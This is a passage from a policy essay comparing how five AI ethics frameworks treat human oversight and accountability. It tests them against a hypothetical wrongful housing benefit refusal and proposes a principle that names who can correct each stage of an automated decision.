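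Three official texts are more detailed. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) calls on everyone with an active role in a system's life to provide safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) allows people to cede control in limited contexts, but says AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability".

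| Text | Human control | Responsibility | The affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | People choose how and whether to delegate | Designers and builders have a stake in the moral effects | An explanation that an authority can audit, in judicial decisions only |
| Floridi and Cowls | People decide what to delegate and can take it back | Someone is accountable for how the system works | No separate route |
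| OECD | People can oversee a system, and override, repair or retire a harmful one | Each actor answers according to role and context | Information that makes a challenge possible |
| European Commission | A person is in the loop, on the loop or in command | Mechanisms ensure accountability for systems and outcomes | Adequate and accessible redress |
| UNESCO | A human makes the final decision where effects are hard to reverse | A person or legal entity answers for every stage | A staff member who can review and correct the decision |

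In *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, Gasparotti (2019) found no major difference between the two sets of guidelines, except that the EU's were clearer and more detailed. UNESCO goes furthest, because it also expects an organisation to justify using AI at all.

### Testing the principles on one refusal

A useful test is the hypothetical woman whose housing benefit claim failed because her tax record counted one payment twice.

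The Asilomar principle and the decide-to-delegate model work best when one person hands one decision to a machine, as a driver does with a route planner. No single handover led to this refusal. The manager delegated the assessment of claims, the designer decided how strict the assessment would be, and the minister wanted savings but delegated nothing to a machine. All three could truthfully say that humans had chosen how to delegate.

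UNESCO and the OECD partly avoid this problem by assigning responsibility across a system's life cycle, which in UNESCO's version runs from research to disassembly and includes financing. But a system's life cycle doesn't include everything that shapes a decision. The housing statute, the caseload and the tax record all shaped the refusal, and none is a stage in the life of the benefits software. Suppose the manager cuts the review staff from five officials to one, which leaves a fifth of the time for each flagged claim. The software hasn't changed, so an auditor who follows its life cycle could easily miss the cut.

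The principles call for human oversight but leave open at which level it should happen. The European guidelines offer three ways to achieve it, and an agency could choose whichever suits it. If a manager approves the cut-off and reads the monthly figures, a human is in command, but nobody looks at the woman's claim. Under UNESCO's text, a human should have the final say when a decision is hard to reverse, and an official who clicks "refuse" after six minutes arguably provides that.

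Even the power to override is ambiguous. The OECD wants people to be able to override a system that risks causing undue harm, and Floridi and Cowls want any delegation to remain "overridable in principle". A manager who can switch off the software meets both conditions, but switching it off would only protect future claimants and would not get the current claimant paid.

Much of the writing on human oversight assumes that whatever control machines gain, people lose, and vice versa. But the benefits software had very little autonomy, and restricting it further would have made no difference to the woman.

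Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, explains the Asilomar principle by contrasting a car that chooses the route with one that chooses the destination. Most people accept the first and would hesitate over the second. At the benefits agency, the minister chose the savings target and the claimant has to live with it. The principle is still satisfied, because the target is a "human-chosen objective".

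Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, criticised the principles for requiring openness only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions. Hibbard was concerned with far more advanced systems, but transparency about purpose and means would be useful here too. If the agency had to publish that it bought the software to reduce spending, a claimant could question that choice. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a set of comments on the EU guidelines, AlgorithmWatch asks whether the AI or the people behind it should be trustworthy, and for a program this simple, the answer has to be the people.

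The OECD's text uses "autonomy" both for a property that AI systems have in varying degrees and for a value that they should respect in individuals. The European guidelines don't use the word in their headline requirement, but say that AI should empower "human beings" to make informed decisions. Either a better screen for the official or a clear letter to the claimant would do that, so the wording leaves open whose autonomy is meant.

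The difference matters because the autonomy of the machine, the reviewer and the claimant can conflict. Giving officials more freedom to depart from a score protects some claimants and exposes others to an official's prejudices. Requiring two officials to approve every payment reduces the software's autonomy but makes claimants wait longer for their rent money. Full automation can increase a claimant's control over her life, for instance by paying her promptly without requiring a form. An instruction to "promote autonomy" doesn't help an agency choose between these arrangements.

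Floridi and Cowls notice part of the difficulty. They write that "we" cede decision-making power to machines, and then observe that a small fraction of humanity develops technologies that affect almost everyone else. The woman ceded no power, because the agency had the power to decide her claim before it bought the software and still has it.

### How an agency could comply and still fail

Suppose the agency resolves to follow all five texts and reorganises its work:

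- The minister approves the purpose of the software. The manager decides to use it and can switch it off.
- An official confirms each refusal before the letter goes out, but can't change the result.
- A named appeals officer can correct any decision in which the software misapplied the rules, but must treat the tax record as accurate.
- The tax authority corrects mistakes on request and sends the agency new data every April.
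- The agency logs every step and tells claimants which data it used.

The woman reads her letter in June, spots the duplicate payment and appeals. The appeals officer finds that the software applied the rules correctly to the income on record, and upholds the refusal. The official can't reverse it. The manager could stop the software for everyone but has no authority over individual claims, and the minister doesn't intervene in them. The tax authority agrees she is right but won't send the corrected figure for ten months.

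Everyone in this arrangement has a defined role, humans chose the objective and decided to delegate, and a person confirms each refusal. The agency could therefore write a fairly convincing report on its compliance with the OECD and Asilomar texts. It would struggle more with the European requirement of "adequate" redress. Its case is weakest under UNESCO's text, because the appeals officer can correct some decisions but not this one. The agency has probably broken the spirit of all five, but it can always answer critics that its arrangements are "appropriate to the context", a phrase found in both the OECD and UNESCO texts.

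### Oversight as an empty procedure

Koulu, a Finnish legal scholar, explains that lawmakers like human oversight in spite of such results because it is a safeguard that an organisation can easily add and an inspector can easily observe. But an inspector can see that an official clicked much more easily than they can tell whether the official could have found the duplicate. Koulu warns that oversight risks becoming "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

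An earlier article, *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020), calls the EU's focus on human control "insufficient and misguided" because EU policy documents overlooked research on how poorly people control automated systems. Koulu also expected ethics guidelines to influence binding law, and thought that oversight would be harder to challenge once it defined people's legal rights. The AI Act partly bears this out. Its recitals repeat the expert group's seven requirements, and its Article 14 makes oversight a legal duty. But Article 14 also mentions automation bias, so the research did have some effect.

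Koulu doesn't want to remove people from legal decisions. Koulu argues that a human decision-maker can use discretion to adapt a general rule to an unusual case, and can meet the person affected, who then feels heard. Both can be lost when the decision-maker becomes an overseer. An official who confirms an algorithm's scores has hardly any discretion and never meets the claimant. Koulu also cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who argues that the pauses and inefficiencies of court procedure may give judges time to think.

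The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a broader criticism in 2019. He argued that the principles of medical ethics work because doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them legal duties. Medicine also has a long history of professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and bodies that can punish doctors who ignore them. AI development has little of this. Zhu and colleagues give much the same reasons why AI principles are hard to apply. In the benefits case, the designer's employer owes duties to its customer, the agency, and the designer may never have thought of the claimant as someone who was owed anything.

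Also in 2019, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues objected that principles conflict as soon as anyone applies them, and that broad agreement on their wording hides disagreement about what to give up. They wanted people to spell out these conflicts. In the earlier example of two thresholds, a principle of human oversight favours the arrangement with a reviewer, but that arrangement wrongly refused more people, so a principle of avoiding harm favours the one without. UNESCO's text acknowledges that its values can conflict and recommends weighing them in context, which leaves the agency to decide between them.

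Evidence from public bodies suggests that these worries are realistic. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of organisations that had tried to put such principles into practice. Impact assessments somewhat improved transparency and privacy while systems were being designed, but these gains faded later because organisations came to care more about documentation than action. Training helped some staff to interpret a system's output but led others to rely on it more. Nine of the studies come from Scandinavia and many cover a single case, so we can learn from them how oversight becomes symbolic, but not how often this happens.

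### Whether law can fill in the detail

Defenders of these texts can reply that principles are supposed to be general. The phrase "fair trial", for example, doesn't specify how many days a defendant needs to prepare. Legislatures and courts supply such details, and a document meant for every government can't set the caseload for one benefits office.

This is a good reply where there is a binding law and a court to apply it. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention credit scores, but the Court of Justice could apply it to SCHUFA because OQ had a right to complain. The OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations aren't legally binding, so a claimant generally can't ask a court to decide what "appropriate" means in them. The reply also depends on lawmakers noticing what the principle omits. If the principle requires only "human oversight", they may well enact a law that requires nothing more specific.

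Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a useful test because it binds most federal departments and ties human involvement to impact. Under the original 2019 version, a department answers a questionnaire about each planned system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Impact level | Typical effects | Human involvement in each decision |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Reversible, and brief or short-term | Not required |
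| III and IV | Hard or impossible to reverse, and lasting | People intervene at specific points, and a human makes the final decision |

The directive also makes a senior official, normally an assistant deputy minister, responsible for the assessment. Departments must test for bias, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The directive is therefore much more specific than any of the five texts, and it places a duty on an identifiable person at the level of deployment.

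It still leaves two difficulties when applied to the housing benefit software. One is choosing the impact level. Most people whom the software wrongly refuses might get their money back within weeks, which points to level II and no reviewer, but a few will lose their homes first. The department sets the level for the whole system before anyone applies, so human involvement depends on the expected impact rather than on what happens to this woman.

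The other difficulty arises even if the department chooses level III, which requires a human to make the final decision. That requirement doesn't specify how long the official has to decide, whether the tax record is on the screen or who can change the cut-off, so the official with eighty claims a day could meet it. The duties to explain and to offer recourse might help the woman more than the official does, if the person who hears her challenge can correct the income figure.

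Gagua and colleagues report that the directive made systems more transparent, but that weak enforcement, among other factors, led to biased testing. They rely on a study from 2020, when departments first had to comply, so this is weak evidence about how the directive works now. Still, the Canadian example only partly supports the reply. Law can add detail to a general principle, but the Canadian rules on human involvement focus on the final decision and leave open most of the earlier choices that determine what a reviewer can do.

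### The person on the receiving end

All of these approaches begin with the people who run or supervise the system. Researchers who study human control usually ask whether a judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgment with a machine's help. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the central question is instead whether the person subject to the decision "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" it.

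This changes the assessment of the compliant agency. The number of people who had a role no longer matters much, because the woman understood the error, questioned it and couldn't get anyone to act. Ji also sees limits in research on recourse, which typically focuses on what people could change about themselves to get a better result. That focus doesn't fit the woman's case, because her income was low enough all along and the agency's record has to change.

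Ji focuses mainly on life-shaping decisions, such as choosing a career, in which people are still working out what they want. A benefit claimant usually knows what she wants, but one of Ji's proposals still fits her case well. Under "counterfactual reparation", institutions would keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people reopen decisions, and help them recover opportunities that a bad decision took away. The woman would need that help if she lost her flat because of the refusal, since paying the missing benefit a year later wouldn't get the flat back.

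"Reshape" is too broad, however, because a claimant who could reshape the entitlement rule in her own case would be deciding her own claim. A more defensible version is that she can correct the facts, describe circumstances the form left out, and get reasons for the rule from someone with authority over it, while changing the rule for everyone is left to politics.

Relying on the affected person to catch mistakes is also risky. Robodebt gave recipients a chance to respond, but it required them to find payslips more than five years old. Ji stresses that people with little money or experience of institutions are least able to cope with the consequences of mistakes. They are also likely to find mistakes hardest to contest. A right to question a decision is valuable only if the organisation does most of the checking.

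### What a better principle would name

A principle fit for staged decisions could read as follows:

> For any automated decision that seriously affects a person, the organisation must publish a list of the levels at which someone makes a choice that shapes the outcome. For each level, it must name the decision-maker by position, say whether that person can change or stop the outcome for one individual or for everyone, and provide a way to contest the choice. The affected person must be able to reach someone with the authority and evidence to correct the decision in time. When a correction reveals an error that may have affected other people, the organisation must look for those people.

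The benefits agency might then have to publish this table:

| Level | Decision-maker | Power to change or stop | Route for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings target | Minister | Can change it for everyone, but has no role in a single claim | Members of parliament, elections |
| Cut-off and caseload | Agency manager | Can change both for future claims, or suspend the software | A complaint that the manager must answer with reasons |
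| Income record | Named post at the tax authority | Can correct the record for one person | A correction request, which the agency must await or replace with payslips |
| Case decision | Official | Can override the score on the evidence | A call or letter before the refusal takes effect |
| Appeal | Tribunal | Can replace the decision, including the income figure | An appeal |

In the compliant but useless arrangement, the official's entry would have read "cannot change the result" and the appeals officer's entry "cannot question the tax record". The agency would have had to publish both entries before it refused anyone. The arrangement would also have broken the third sentence of the principle, which is about power as well as disclosure. The manager would answer for the cut-off even though a designer at the supplier suggested 70, because the manager could have changed it.

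For the Australian aged care tool, the table would have shown from the start that the delegate had no power over the funding level. The government could still have removed overrides, but senators would not have needed a hearing to learn the delegate's role. The principle would have helped less with Robodebt. Officials could have filled in every row and still had no legal basis for averaging, though the duty to look for others with the same error would have made it harder to pay the people who won at the tribunal and keep billing everyone else.

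This seems general enough to count as a principle rather than a rule, because it names no technology, sets no numbers and would suit a bank as well as a benefits agency. A serious objection is that organisations will fill in the table and change nothing, as happened with some impact assessments. Gagua and colleagues found that clearly defined roles and structures often improved accountability, but that some people in those roles lacked the institutional power to act. An outside body would therefore have to check the entries, for instance by submitting test claims with a known error and timing the correction. Green's proposal that agencies test their reviewers before launch would help for the same reason.

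Publishing names by position could also create new scapegoats. If the manager's entry lists responsibility for the caseload but the finance ministry sets the staffing budget, the manager will take the blame for someone else's choice. Adding a row for the ministry would fix this, but every extra row makes the table harder for a claimant to use. She would probably find the full list less useful than a short version in the refusal letter that names one person who can correct the decision and gives a deadline for their reply.
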